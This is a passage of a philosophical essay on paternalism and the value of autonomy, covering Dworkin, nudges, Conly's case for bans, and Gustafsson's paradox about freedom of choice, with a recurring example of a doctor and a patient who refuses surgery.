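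Dworkin therefore thinks that Mill also relies on a different argument, about the value of choosing itself. Mill says that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, and he treats individuality as an element of well-being. On this argument, the doctor who coerces his patient fails to treat her as an independent agent, even if her choice is foolish. This argument comes much closer to justifying an absolute rule against paternalism, although it too allows some exceptions, such as interference that preserves a person's ability to choose in future.

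Dworkin himself proposes asking which restrictions rational people would agree to in advance, knowing that they will sometimes be ignorant, frightened or weak-willed. He compares such an agreement to an insurance policy. Odysseus made one when he told his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Citizens haven't usually asked for particular restrictions, so Dworkin has to argue that rational people would accept them. He thinks they could agree to some restrictions on decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, such as taking an addictive drug. They might also accept a compulsory waiting period before suicide, but not an absolute prohibition. He thinks they would be most likely to consent to interference that preserves or improves a person's ability to make and carry out her own decisions.

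It is harder to know what they would accept when somebody's values look strange. A man might know exactly how dangerous it is to drive without a seat belt but insist that fastening one is too much trouble. Dworkin thinks the man is probably overrating the inconvenience by his own standards, since after a serious crash he would admit that it had been trivial. Dworkin says he doesn't wear a seat belt either, which he attributes to never having felt the danger as real. Requiring a belt also barely restricts the man, because he can still drive wherever he likes. A ban on mountaineering might save lives too, but it could deprive a climber of something central to her identity.

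Since lawmakers can be ignorant, malicious or stupid, Dworkin adds two safeguards. The authorities must produce strong evidence of the harm they want to prevent, and they must choose the least restrictive way of preventing it, even if it is much more expensive.

Rational people probably would not agree to let doctors operate by force on adults who understand what they are refusing. They might agree to a delay before a refusal became final, in case the patient was panicking. But Dworkin grants that a Christian Scientist may care more about rejecting a blood transfusion than about staying alive, and this patient could have reasons that matter as much to her. If she still refused after the delay, the presumption against forcing her would stand.

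### Nudges

Psychologists have since found that people make some mistakes predictably. They show status quo bias and tend to give distant benefits too little weight. Such findings turn Mill's argument against him. If freedom is valuable only because free people generally choose well, it is worth less where they predictably choose badly.

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a lawyer, responded with what they called libertarian paternalism. They wanted governments and employers to help people with nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that predictably affect what people do. A nudge doesn't forbid anything or significantly change anyone's financial incentives. An employer can enrol its staff in a pension and let them opt out, which raises saving because few people bother to leave. A highway authority can paint lane lines closer together before a sharp bend, which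 makes drivers slow down because they think they are going faster than they are.

Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should serve people's ends as those people see them. They also argue that some influence is unavoidable. A school cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and the children will eat more of it whether it is fruit or cake. Arranging the food at random doesn't make the children's choices any more independent.

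The doctor faces a choice of this kind when he decides whether to quote the operation's survival rate or its death rate. Thaler and Sunstein would presumably have him give the survival rate first if he thought the operation served the patient's own goals. He could also book a provisional date and let her cancel, but he would have to accept her decision if she did.

But he can give her both figures. The argument that influence is unavoidable shows only that he must present the choice somehow, and some presentations rely on her reasoning more than others do. Many nudges work by exploiting a mistake. People who stay in a pension scheme because they never got round to leaving it benefit from their inertia but get no practice in correcting it, which Mill would count as a drawback.

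Secrecy makes the problem worse, because someone who doesn't know about an influence can't decide whether to resist it. The encyclopedia describes an experiment in which a picture of a pair of eyes above an office coffee machine made workers more likely to pay for their coffee, though most of them either hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with paying. Nudgers can often avoid this objection by being open. Researchers studying end-of-life care told people that a default had been chosen because defaults usually work, and the default was just as effective.

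Fox and Tannenbaum found in 2015 that Americans on the left supported nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed them when the aims were conservative, while those on the right did the reverse. Some complaints about manipulation may therefore be complaints about the nudge's purpose. Officials have politics too, so the finding should also worry anyone who expects them to nudge people only towards ends those people already have.

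### Conly's case for bans

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that nudges give us "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people, which fails to respect their capacity to reason, yet still leave them free to ruin their health or finances. She would ban cigarettes and trans-fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more and limit how much they can borrow.

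Conly starts with the example of a man who is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he won't believe a warning, she would grab his arm, however indignant he was. Few people would object, since he is making a mistake about a fact and doesn't want to be poisoned. Conly argues that many other situations are essentially the same. Smokers know that cigarettes are dangerous, but often only in the way that people know they will die one day, without it affecting what they do. Education hasn't been enough to fix this. When she wrote, about a fifth of American adults still smoked, and she thought most of them probably wished they didn't.

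A soft paternalist would say the two cases differ because the smoker is informed and the man with the anti-freeze isn't. Conly replies that being informed and acting voluntarily are both matters of degree, so there is no natural point at which interference becomes wrong. She thinks whether it is justified depends only on its benefits and drawbacks.

This argument is too quick, because two cases can differ greatly even if no sharp line separates them. A patient who has read about the operation, talked to people who had it and thought for a month is much better informed than a man who has mistaken anti-freeze for a drink. If being informed makes a choice more worthy of respect, it can do so by degrees, and overriding the patient's choice would need a correspondingly larger benefit than stopping the man from drinking.

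Conly's argument has more force against people who accept heavy taxes on cigarettes but reject a ban. She asks why it is wrong to make smoking illegal if it is right to price people out of it. Mill also thought that taxing drink purely to discourage drinking was justifiable only if prohibition was, but he rejected both. He noticed that such a tax prohibits drinking only for people who can't afford it, and penalizes everyone else who drinks. That is unfair to the poor, but a tax on cigarettes lets someone who cares a great deal about smoking pay the tax and carry on, whereas a ban makes her stop.

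Conly doesn't want to ban everything unwise. She would accept a ban only if it met four conditions:

1. The activity works against the long-term ends of the people who do it.
2. The ban is effective in preventing it.
3. The benefits of the ban are greater than its costs.
4. The ban is the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

Conly thinks a ban on making and importing cigarettes meets these conditions because most smokers want long, healthy lives, the ban would stop most of them from smoking, the gain in health would outweigh the lost pleasure, and milder measures have left millions of people smoking. The last condition protects liberty less than Dworkin's demand for the least restrictive alternative. If an advertising campaign worked as well as a ban but cost ten times as much, Dworkin would require the campaign, while Conly could prefer the ban.

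### Objections to Conly

The most common complaint is that a ban treats adults like children. Conly answers that it is cruel, and hardly respectful, to stand by while people ruin their lives through errors they can't help. She also stresses that everyone makes these errors. This makes a ban less insulting, because a law that also restrains legislators and professors doesn't single anyone out as especially incapable. But it can still insult someone who has thought carefully about smoking and likes it enough to accept the risk. She will take the ban to mean that the government considers her judgement worthless on a subject she knows well.

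A related worry is that planners will impose their own values. Conly's first condition is meant to prevent this, and a reviewer in *Contemporary Political Theory* (2014) describes her view as "means-only" paternalism, in which the government helps people reach goals they have set for themselves. This also gives her a good answer to part of Mill's argument. As Dworkin points out in his review of *Against Autonomy*, Mill claimed that people know their own feelings and circumstances best, and he may simply have assumed that they are also best at choosing the means to their ends. Conly can accept Mill's claim without accepting this assumption. A smoker may know that she wants to see her grandchildren grow up and still misjudge how much smoking reduces her chances of doing so.

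But a law can't easily treat her differently from a neighbour with different goals. Suppose that 70 of every 100 smokers wish they could stop, and the other 30 would still smoke if they were thinking clearly. A ban helps the 70 get what they want but overrides the goals of the 30. Conly can count their frustration as a harm and conclude that the ban's benefits outweigh it, but she can't tell those 30 people that the ban serves their own goals.

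Dworkin thinks her examples hide this problem because they mostly concern health, which she tends to assume people put first. But some people put other things ahead of health, and they don't seem to be mistaken about how to get what they want. Skiers risk an early death to ski, some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy so that they can still have children, and others would rather die than live as amputees.

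Conly also has to explain why a government with these powers wouldn't abuse them. She says that because everyone shares the same weaknesses, the evidence of human error gives no group the right to rule others. The laws she wants would come from an elected government. Officials might still misuse them, but people can misuse any system of law, and on the whole we have found law worth having. This is a persuasive answer to the fear of dictatorship, but less so to the more ordinary danger that elected legislators, who share those weaknesses, will make bad decisions about other people's lives. Conly can reply that legislators on a committee can think more clearly about cigarettes than a smoker who is craving one, although cigarette companies can lobby the committee.

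She treats the fear of a slide towards wider control in the same way. Each new restriction must pass the test on its own, so accepting a ban on cigarettes doesn't commit anyone to banning skiing. Critics want a fixed boundary, but she thinks they have never found a defensible one. Seat-belt laws, which most people accept, already protect competent adults from themselves. So do prescription requirements for many medicines, although Mill opposed a very similar rule for poisons. Still, a cost-benefit test prevents the slide only if those applying it are honest about the costs and benefits. A fixed boundary would protect people even from officials who had persuaded themselves that the benefits were enormous.

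Dworkin's objection about punishment is harder to answer. A reckless driver goes to prison because she endangered other people, but a motorcyclist without a helmet endangers only himself, and Dworkin doubts that he deserves condemnation for imprudence, let alone a sentence. Conly admits that such punishment seems undeserved in some sense, and would often rather pursue manufacturers than users. Dworkin agrees that this is better, but a cigarette manufacturer can then ask why he should go to jail for selling people something they want and are willing to pay a lot for. The answer would have to be that his customers make bad decisions and that jailing him is the most efficient way to stop them. That is an uncomfortable justification for jailing someone, but the objection counts only against criminal penalties. A government could still tax the product, or require cars that won't start until the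 driver fastens her seat belt.

Conly also argues that even someone who counts liberty as part of a happy life should sometimes restrict it to have more of it overall. Dworkin replies that the bans Conly proposes mostly exchange liberty for health or longer life. Very few of those bans would be justified if a paternalist could restrict a person's liberty only to give that same person more liberty. A longer life does give a person more time to make choices, but someone may reasonably prefer fewer years with more control over them.

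Conly's view of the operation would depend on why the patient refuses it. If she wants above all to avoid pain, and refuses only because next month's surgery feels more real to her than the following ten years, she is defeating her own ends. That would satisfy the first condition, but probably not the others. Forced surgery might frighten other patients away from hospitals, and an hour with someone who had recovered from the operation might be enough to change her mind. Conly also wants interference to come from general rules made by governments, not from individuals acting as they see fit, so the doctor couldn't act on his own. If the patient refuses because she cares about something else more than about avoiding pain, she has made no error for him to correct.

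Hospitals give competent adults an absolute right to refuse treatment instead of making these calculations for each patient, even though they know some will be worse off for using it. Dworkin says it isn't clear how anyone who judges only by consequences can justify this. Mill's instrumental argument justifies it at least in part. Patients may be more willing to seek help and speak honestly if they know that doctors can never force treatment on them, and a rule with exceptions might not reassure them. But if a hospital found that exceptions in some kind of case didn't discourage patients in this way, this justification would no longer apply to those cases.

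### Hanna's broader defence

Jason Hanna goes further than Conly in *In Our Best Interest* (2018). He argues that intervening in a person's affairs is permissible whenever it serves her best interest and doesn't wrong anyone else. This principle covers even fully informed and voluntary choices, and it isn't restricted to laws or to cases in which someone has chosen the wrong means to her own ends.

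The unsafe bridge example gives this view some support. Soft paternalists stop the man because he doesn't know about the damage and the fall would be bad for him. His ignorance alone can't be the reason, since nobody would think of seizing him for not knowing that the bridge had recently been painted green. But if his good is a reason to stop him while he is ignorant, opponents of the view have to explain why it isn't a good enough reason once he knows. They can answer that it is still a reason, but that an informed adult has the authority to decide whether others may act on it. Someone who values freedom only as a means can't give that answer, because on that view people have no authority over their own lives beyond what promotes their welfare.

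Hanna's view also makes it harder to keep the planner's own values out of the decision. How much coercion it permits depends on what counts as a person's best interest. If a patient's best interest is what she would want when informed, the doctor has to start from her own goals, much as Conly would require. If it consists of the goods on an objective list, he may conclude that she cares about the wrong things. He would then be imposing his values on her, and Hanna would have to defend this by saying that values can be mistaken and that the patient's are. That defence works only if the doctor is right, and Mill's reasons for doubting that he is matter more the less he relies on what she wants.

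So Hanna's doctor would need to be much more careful than such a bold principle suggests. He would have to count her anger, her fear of hospitals, whatever she hoped to gain by refusing, and the chance that he had misjudged her. But if the operation would still be best for her and would wrong nobody else, he could go ahead even though she had understood exactly what she was refusing.

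## The view that choosing is part of a good life

Hanna's careful doctor could count her pain, anger and fear and still leave out the fact that somebody else decided what would happen to her body. Philosophers who think self-direction is good in itself count this as a further loss to her.

Suppose two women have the same operation and recover equally well. The first agreed to it. The second was under anaesthetic for something else when her surgeon noticed the problem and fixed it without asking. She would have said yes, and she believes her pain went away by itself. If self-direction is only a means to welfare, the surgeon's decision probably left her no worse off. If it is part of welfare, the first woman's life goes slightly better for her, because she made an important decision herself.

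Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, puts autonomy on an objective list, along with goods such as knowledge and achievement, so a large enough gain in another good can outweigh a loss of autonomy. Suppose that making her own decision about an operation is worth as much to a patient as two years without pain. On this view, her doctor should respect her refusal if the operation would give her one such year, but override it if the operation would give her ten, unless her anger and fear would be bad enough to make up the difference. Anyone who holds this view has to say roughly how much autonomy is worth, and there is no agreed way to work that out.

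### Being the author of one's life

Mill argues that choosing is valuable in itself in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, on individuality. He admits that if a man let other people choose his plan of life, they might guide him along a good path and keep him out of harm's way. But the man would need no ability except an ape-like talent for imitation, and Mill asks what his comparative worth as a human being would then be. Mill also imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace real people with them.

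Even Bentham, who was content for his pupils to be happy machines, could agree with Mill about the automatons, since they presumably don't enjoy anything. The well-guided man is a harder case for Bentham, because the man may be happy. But Mill asks about the man's worth, which is different from his welfare. Courage, for example, makes a soldier admirable but may also get him killed. Wall applies this distinction to autonomy, which might make a life more excellent without making it better for the person living it. Mill needs autonomy to be good for the person, but he asserts this more than he argues for it.

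In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She didn't choose her parents, her native language or her body, but her decisions shape much of what follows. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough to eat but can decide little more than whether to sleep now or later. He also imagines a woman on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so all her decisions are about staying alive. Nobody is coercing either of them, but neither has much say in how their life goes. Raz concludes that autonomy requires an adequate range of options as well as independence from other people.

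His test of adequacy is whether a person's options let her use, or decline to develop, the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use. These include moving around, exercising the senses and engaging the imagination, the affections and the mind. Wall objects that an Old Order Amish community seems to pass this test, although it hardly encourages its members to decide for themselves how to live. Wall also thinks that different people need different options. A man who has organised his life around a family farm may be unable to continue the life he chose if the market drives him out of business, even if a hundred other jobs are open to him.

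Choosing may be good for someone even when an expert could choose for her, partly because there is often no better life for the expert to pick. A talented woman might become a nurse or a violinist. Each life has something the other lacks, and reason may not require her to rank either one higher. Nozick thought that people express their individuality in how they settle questions like this. An adviser who chose for her wouldn't be correcting a mistake, because neither choice would be one. The patient who refuses the operation may be in a similar position, since no medical fact determines how many years of pain would outweigh whatever she wants to avoid by refusing.

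This argument applies only to choices among worthwhile options. Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so a man who freely devotes himself to cruelty doesn't have a better life for having chosen it.

Wall also separates having control from getting what one wants. He imagines someone who has almost no options but happens to lead the life she would have chosen. In another case, a person thinks she has several options, deliberates, and picks the only one that was ever available. Wall expects her to judge, once she finds out, that her choice lacked something significant. A doctor could put his patient in this position by asking for her consent while intending to operate whatever she said. If she agreed, she would get the operation she had chosen for her own reasons, but her decision would have mattered less than she thought. Wall's judgement seems right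 here too, although some of our unease may just be disapproval of a doctor who was ready to ignore a refusal.

### Starving and fasting

Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen about the value of having an alternative. Two people are starving. One has no choice, while the other is fasting because of his religious beliefs and could eat. Sen thinks the second person is better off overall, even though both are equally hungry.

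Going without food counts as fasting only if the person could have eaten. A sceptic might say that a person who is fasting and a person who is starving don't end up with the same thing, and Sen recognises that one could describe the case this way. But that description still depends on the option the fasting person turned down.

That doesn't prove that the option adds value of its own, since it may only make something else valuable possible, in this case a religious observance. In *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, Pellegrino (2014) argues that freedom in general enables other things to have value but contributes none itself. He compares three lives. Ludwig becomes a fine pianist because adults sat him at a piano before he knew what one was. Franz, the son of poor peasants, discovers music late, chooses it and becomes an acclaimed violinist. Wolfgang drifts freely from one passion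 to another, fails at everything and ends up on welfare. Pellegrino ranks Franz's life first, Ludwig's second and Wolfgang's last. He argues that if freedom had value regardless of what people did with it, Wolfgang's life would rank above Ludwig's.

But that follows only if nothing except freedom has value. Someone who values both freedom and achievement can also rank the three as Pellegrino does, because Ludwig's achievements may be worth more than Wolfgang's freedom.

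Pellegrino has a better objection to the view that more options always mean more value. If each extra option adds value however worthless it is, then a large enough set of worthless options will be better than a small set that contains a good one. He calls this the liberal repugnant conclusion. One way to avoid it is to say that extra options add less and less. If the first worthless option adds one unit, the next half a unit and the next a quarter, they can never add up to more than two units, so a good option worth five will always outweigh them. A simpler way is to say that worthless options add nothing.

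If freedom matters only because it makes other valuable things possible, a patient who is operated on against her will has less to complain about. Some things, such as making a vow or giving a present, are valuable only if people do them freely. But relief from pain is good for her whether or not she agreed to the treatment. To make a stronger complaint, she would need to show that deciding about her own body is itself one of the valuable things that force destroys.

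Thomas Hurka offers a reason to think that choosing is part of a good life. According to Gustafsson, Hurka regards agency as an ideal that people realise by having a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. A woman with only one option determines nothing, but if she has ten, she determines which one she takes and that she doesn't take the other nine. She can, as Hurka puts it, "say no nine times", and she is responsible for each refusal. On this account, the man who fasts is better off because he is responsible for refusing food.

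*The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* uses the same idea of agency to reach a different conclusion. It argues that people can make their agency effective only by choosing, so a doctor who forces treatment on a competent adult doesn't realise the patient's agency, even if refusing treatment would have hindered it. On this view, respecting the refusal is valuable because agency requires choice, and autonomy is not a good in itself. Hurka could reply that if effective agency is good in itself, and a person can have it only by choosing, then her choosing is part of the good and not a separate means to it.

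### Handing important choices to experts

Some philosophers argue that autonomy is valuable in itself because we wouldn't hand over our most important choices to other people, even if we thought they would choose better. If we cared only about results, we would be happy to let them choose. *The value of autonomy in medical ethics* (Varelius, 2006) tests this argument on two imaginary women.

The first, whom he calls A, can let experts choose her husband and her career. She knows of studies showing that people are significantly more satisfied with marriages and jobs that experts have chosen. She has had many failed relationships and has disliked every job she has had. Varelius thinks she would welcome the experts' help, and that she could be reluctant only if she weren't really interested in finding a suitable husband and a good career.

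He then supposes that she turns the experts down. She marries and divorces twice, comes to hate her work, becomes depressed and drinks. A friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life. A answers that the one thing she can be proud of is that she brought about the disaster herself. Varelius says we could take this only as a bitter joke, but it would be a serious answer if autonomy had value for her apart from its results.

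The second woman in Varelius's example, B, already likes her fiancé and her job, and the experts could make her only slightly happier. Varelius thinks she might well accept. If she refused, it could be because she is attached to her fiancé or doubts the experts know her well enough. Neither reason requires her to value autonomy for its own sake. Varelius says when he considers his own reluctance to let others choose for him, he finds only distrust of their ability to choose better.

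The two cases are effective against the claim that people would never trade their autonomy for happiness. Jonathan Glover, whom Varelius discusses, already allows that we might give it up to escape hideous torture or madness, and A's case suggests that we would give it up for much less. But someone who regards self-direction as one good among several expects this. She can say that A's self-direction was worth something but that two divorces, depression and alcoholism far outweighed it. Her claim is about lives that are otherwise equal, whereas Varelius gives A a choice between a good life and a ruined one.

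A is right not to take pride in the disaster. Varelius explains this by arguing that bad choices are worse for us the more they are our own doing. But if so, who made a choice affects how well a life goes, apart from the choice's other results. Varelius would then have to explain why making a choice ourselves can make a bad outcome worse but can't make a good one better. Raz could accept that it does both, since on his view autonomy adds value only when people use it well.

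Varelius also points out that delegating a choice can itself be an autonomous decision. A patient who agrees to surgery doesn't choose each cut, but she is still autonomous, particularly if she can withdraw her consent. So even if people did refuse to delegate, he argues, this couldn't show that they valued autonomy, because they wouldn't lose any by delegating.

Whether he is right about that depends on what an autonomous life is. Wall distinguishes a life that a person chose autonomously from one in which she continues to make her own decisions. Mill's discussion of Mormon polygamy illustrates the difference. He accepted that the women entered these marriages freely, yet called the arrangement a riveting of chains on half the community. Wall thinks that if autonomy contributes to welfare, it must be the continuing kind, since otherwise someone who freely gave up all further control would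 have lost nothing. On his view, A would lose some autonomy if she let experts run her whole life, but very little if she took their advice about one job and could resign.

Varelius's point about delegation also counts against the doctor. A woman might be happy to let experts find her a husband and still be furious if they arranged the wedding without asking her. The patient hasn't delegated anything. People's willingness to accept expert help is not evidence that they don't mind having it forced on them.

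### Ranking option sets

If having options is good in itself, we should be able to say which sets of options are better in this respect. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) traces the formal study of this question to Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu in 1990. The simplest method is to count options, but by that measure a choice among fifty nearly identical cars offers much more freedom than a choice between a car and a house. Sen argued that the value of the options matters too.

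A natural improvement is to count only the options that the person herself would rank highest, but then losing an option can stop counting as a loss of freedom once she gets used to it. Costella shows this using a ranking by Clemens Puppe and Xu. To compare two situations, the ranking pools their options, picks out the ones the person likes best, and counts how many of those each situation offers. Suppose Bob can be a doctor or a farmer, and would rather be a doctor. Then a new government closes the medical schools, so he can only be a farmer. The first situation scores one and the second scores zero. But if Bob adjusts to the ban and comes to prefer farming, each situation scores one, because both offer farming. The ranking then implies that the ban no longer makes any difference to his freedom.

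To avoid this, several theorists count the options that a reasonable person might prefer, regardless of what Bob prefers now. Somebody then has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and as Costella says, no definition is generally accepted. She instead asks which options help a person express herself. For example, you express yourself in choosing a present for your partner only if you could have chosen something meaningfully different.

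Gustafsson aims to show that sets of options cannot be sensibly ranked by the intrinsic value of the freedom of choice they offer. His argument uses the idea of reasonable preference, but only in cases that seem uncontroversial.

### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson's example has three options: buying insurance, skipping it and getting it free. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy or skip, since buying is safer and skipping is cheaper, but they would all prefer free insurance to either. He calls an option feasible if a person can choose it or if someone forces it on her, so a set with one option represents a situation in which she has no choice. For example, {buy} means that she has to buy insurance.

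He argues for five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable:

1. If rational people could prefer either of two options to the other, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one of them.
2. Adding options doesn't improve freedom of choice if every rational person would prefer something already in the set to each of them. Such options are dominated.
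3. Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse, as long as the original ones remain.
4. No situation with only one option offers better freedom of choice than any other situation with only one option.
5. If one set offers at least as good freedom of choice as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first offers at least as good freedom of choice as the third.

These conditions concern only the value of the freedom that a set of options offers. Getting insurance free is a better outcome than having to buy it, but if you can't refuse it either way, you have the same freedom of choice. To support the condition about dominated options, Gustafsson quotes Sen's example of a second car that is much like the first except for a defective gearbox. You would have no reason to choose the second car, even though it is an extra option.

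The sixth condition is that, as in the insurance example, there are two options that rational people could rank either way and a third that they would all prefer to both. Gustafsson borrows a medical example from Robert Sugden. One dental operation is painful but has no side effects, another is painless but has side effects, and a third has neither pain nor side effects. Patients can reasonably disagree about which of the first two is better, but everyone should prefer the third.

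The six conditions contradict one another. With the insurance options, the proof runs as follows:

1. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom of choice as {free}, because adding options never makes it worse.
2. {buy, skip, free} doesn't offer better freedom of choice than {free}, because buying and skipping are dominated by free insurance.
3. So {buy, skip, free} and {free} offer equally good freedom of choice.
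4. {buy, skip, free} offers at least as good freedom of choice as {buy, skip}, again because adding options never makes it worse.
5. {buy, skip} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}, because rational people could prefer either option.
6. So {free} offers better freedom of choice than {buy}. It is as good as the set of all three, which is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}.
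7. But {free} can't offer better freedom of choice than {buy}, because neither offers any choice.

At least one of the conditions must therefore be false. Gustafsson rejects the condition that having both of two reasonable options is better than having only one, which is the only condition that requires one option set to offer better freedom of choice than another. If freedom of choice has no intrinsic value, all option sets are equal in that respect, and the other conditions about value hold automatically. He concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to.

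Sugden objected that a similar argument would show that democracy has no intrinsic value, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. Gustafsson answers that democracy is probably valuable only as a means, and that there is little reason to accept one of Arrow's conditions. The second answer is more useful, because an impossibility proof is only as persuasive as its least plausible condition. Gustafsson's own argument therefore also depends on each of its conditions being plausible.

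### Attacking the conditions

Hurka would reject the claim that dominated options add nothing, and if he is right, the proof fails at its second line. If saying no is valuable, a woman who can turn down two worse insurance policies has something that a woman with free insurance and no alternatives lacks.

Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her lower her own salary to any amount she likes. She is under no pressure to do so and keeps her present salary. She can now turn down hundreds of lower salaries, and on Hurka's account this is a gain in itself. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the new options have any intrinsic value. They aren't trivial in their effects, since halving her salary would change her life a great deal.

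He also has an argument for anyone the example doesn't convince. He starts with free insurance and adds two more free policies that differ from it only in ways no rational person would care about. This shouldn't improve anyone's freedom of choice. He then makes the two new policies worse, until one costs money and the other provides no cover. This shouldn't improve freedom of choice either. So adding the two dominated options all at once can't improve it.

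Hurka could reject the first step and insist that even a choice between identical tins of soup has some value. A more promising reply is that only some dominated options matter. An official who turns down a bribe shows integrity that he couldn't have shown without the offer, even if no rational and decent person would accept it. Costella's idea of self-expression could explain why the bribe matters and the lower salaries don't. But Gustafsson needs only one case in which all his conditions hold. Turning down the chance to pay for something free expresses little about anyone, so the contradiction still arises in the insurance example.

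Another reply is that an extra option can do harm. A person who can only buy insurance or go without it has to decide how much risk she can accept. Once she is also offered free insurance, she has nothing to decide. If the intrinsic value lies in choosing between options she could rationally take, the free offer removes that value.

To show a problem with this view, Gustafsson supposes that the third option is only slightly better, by each person's own standards, than whichever of the other two she prefers. If the significant decision is worth ten units and the better outcome is worth a hundredth of a unit, giving her the third option would make her worse off by almost ten units. Even stranger, a dentist who acted on this view might hide the operation that has neither pain nor side effects, so that his patient could have the benefit of a meaningful choice between the other two.

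Some also deny that anyone ever has only one option. Matthew Kramer says that even a person with an unstoppable wall moving towards her can either walk or let the wall push her. But a sedated patient has no such choice, and Gustafsson's definition covers her because it includes outcomes that someone else forces on a person. A follower of Hume might instead deny that reason requires anyone to prefer free insurance. But then it would also be rational to prefer the car with the defective gearbox, and adding that car to someone's options would count as improving her freedom of choice.

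### Two ideas of valuable choice

Gustafsson's theorem is a variation on one that Peter Jones and Robert Sugden published in 1982. They illustrated it with a prisoner whose guards stop locking his cell at night but will shoot him if he leaves. On one of their conditions, a man who can stay in his cell or go out and get shot has better freedom of choice than a man the guards will shoot regardless. Gustafsson thinks a defender of freedom could reject that, because the first man's only advantage may be that he doesn't have to die. Gustafsson's version avoids the problem by giving value only to choices between options that rational people could rank either way. The choice Colossus offers between obedience and death usually wouldn't meet that condition.

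Jones and Sugden thought the paradox arose because people confuse two ideas about what makes a set of options valuable. One is that it can satisfy many different reasonable preferences, and the other is that it requires a person to make a significant choice. They didn't conclude that freedom of choice lacks intrinsic value.

Each idea conflicts with a different condition. If what matters is satisfying reasonable preferences, {free} is better than {buy}, because free insurance suits everybody but compulsory purchase doesn't suit people who would rather save the money. So sets with one option are not all equal. If what matters is significant choice, {buy, skip} is better than {buy, skip, free}, so adding an option can make things worse. All the conditions look plausible because we have one idea in mind when we consider some of them and the other idea when we consider the rest.

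Gustafsson replies that his conditions should apply to the combined value of freedom of choice, which takes both ideas into account. But if one of the ideas makes {free} better than {buy}, their combined values will normally differ too, so someone who accepts both ideas has no reason to expect the combination to satisfy every condition.

Gustafsson has a stronger reply, which he makes to Sen. Sen imagines that someone forces you to read *Cymbeline* on a Sunday when you would have chosen *Cymbeline* anyway. He says it would be absurd to claim that you are just as unfree as if they had forced you to read the memoirs of a matinee idol. Gustafsson answers that you have no choice of book in either case, so Sen must mean something wider than freedom of choice, such as the freedom to lead the life you would choose to lead. Satisfying many reasonable preferences is also something other than freedom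 of choice, since getting what you would have chosen is different from choosing it. So Gustafsson can set aside the first of Jones and Sugden's ideas. Defenders of the second must accept that an extra good option can reduce the value of choosing.

### Whether the paradox affects autonomy

Raz and Wall can accept more of Gustafsson's argument than Hurka can. They value living on one's own terms, which requires options, but Wall denies that having more options is always better for autonomy. Someone who knows that she can't resist gambling may govern herself better in a town without a casino. A couple who marry give up some future options, but the commitment is one way of shaping their lives. So even if option sets can't be consistently ranked by freedom of choice, self-direction may still have intrinsic value.

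The paradox can return in a new form if we rank situations by how much valuable self-direction they allow. Four claims about this ranking still seem plausible: a person directs her life more if she can choose between two reasonable options, dominated options add nothing, extra options do no harm, and people with no choice are all equally badly placed. Given transitivity and a case like the insurance example, these claims lead to the same contradiction.

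Wall's view makes Gustafsson's contradiction harder to produce for the choices that matter most to autonomy, because it assesses autonomy over a whole life or a large part of one. Over that period, it is much harder to find an option that every rational person would prefer. Free insurance is better than either buying insurance or going without it. But if some people can reasonably prefer nursing to music and others music to nursing, there may be no third career that all of them must prefer to both. Gustafsson could still invent a career so good that nobody could reasonably turn it down.

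The other way is to accept that an extra option can sometimes make a decision less significant, which is a real but very small loss. Losing one hard choice about insurance barely affects how much someone shapes her own life. A defender of autonomy can also object to the dentist who hides the best operation, since his patient would be following his plan without knowing it, whereas a patient who faces the same two operations because nobody has invented a better one is not under anyone's control. Wall would probably give this difference less weight than many liberals would, because he thinks people exaggerate how much worse it is when another person, rather than nature, limits our options. Even so, someone who never faced a serious decision, because one option was always obviously best, would have had little part in shaping her life. It isn't absurd to think that she had missed something, even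 if most of us would gladly swap places with her.

So the paradox is a serious problem for the view that options are good in themselves and more of them can't hurt. It is much less of a problem for the view that a person's life goes better when her own reasons shape it. That view still relies on judgements about particular cases, such as the woman whose surgeon never asked, and the arguments so far don't prove that people who don't share those judgements are mistaken.

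The view also gives the patient limited protection. Like Conly, Wall thinks that a restriction now can be worth accepting if it gives a person more control over her life as a whole. Ten years of severe pain could prevent the patient from working, travelling or thinking clearly, and a forced operation might let her do all three again. The doctor could then say that he was overriding one decision so that she could make thousands of later ones. He would have to allow for the fact that this decision might matter more to her than most of the others, but he could still operate if doing so let her make enough later ones.

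## The view that a person has authority over her own life

A doctor who forces an operation on his patient so that she can make thousands of later decisions is treating her autonomy as something to increase, like her mobility. She could reply that when she told him the decision was hers, she meant that he had no right to make it, however much good he could do, and not that she wanted as much self-direction as possible.

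### Benefits and claims

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, distinguishes autonomy as benefit from autonomy as demand. A benefit makes a person's life go better, so anyone who cares about her has a reason to want her to have it. A demand is a claim she has the authority to make on other people, in this case that they let her make her own choices within certain limits. Someone can care about her a great deal and still fail to respect that claim.

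Darwall gives the example of parents deciding whether a small child has to eat a healthy food she dislikes. They can properly consider her welfare alone. But suppose she comes back to live with them in middle age, and they urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli. They have taken into account that running her own life matters to a grown woman's welfare, and concluded that eating the broccoli would matter more to it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken, but he objects to their reasoning even if they are right, because they have treated what she eats as a question about her welfare when it is her decision.

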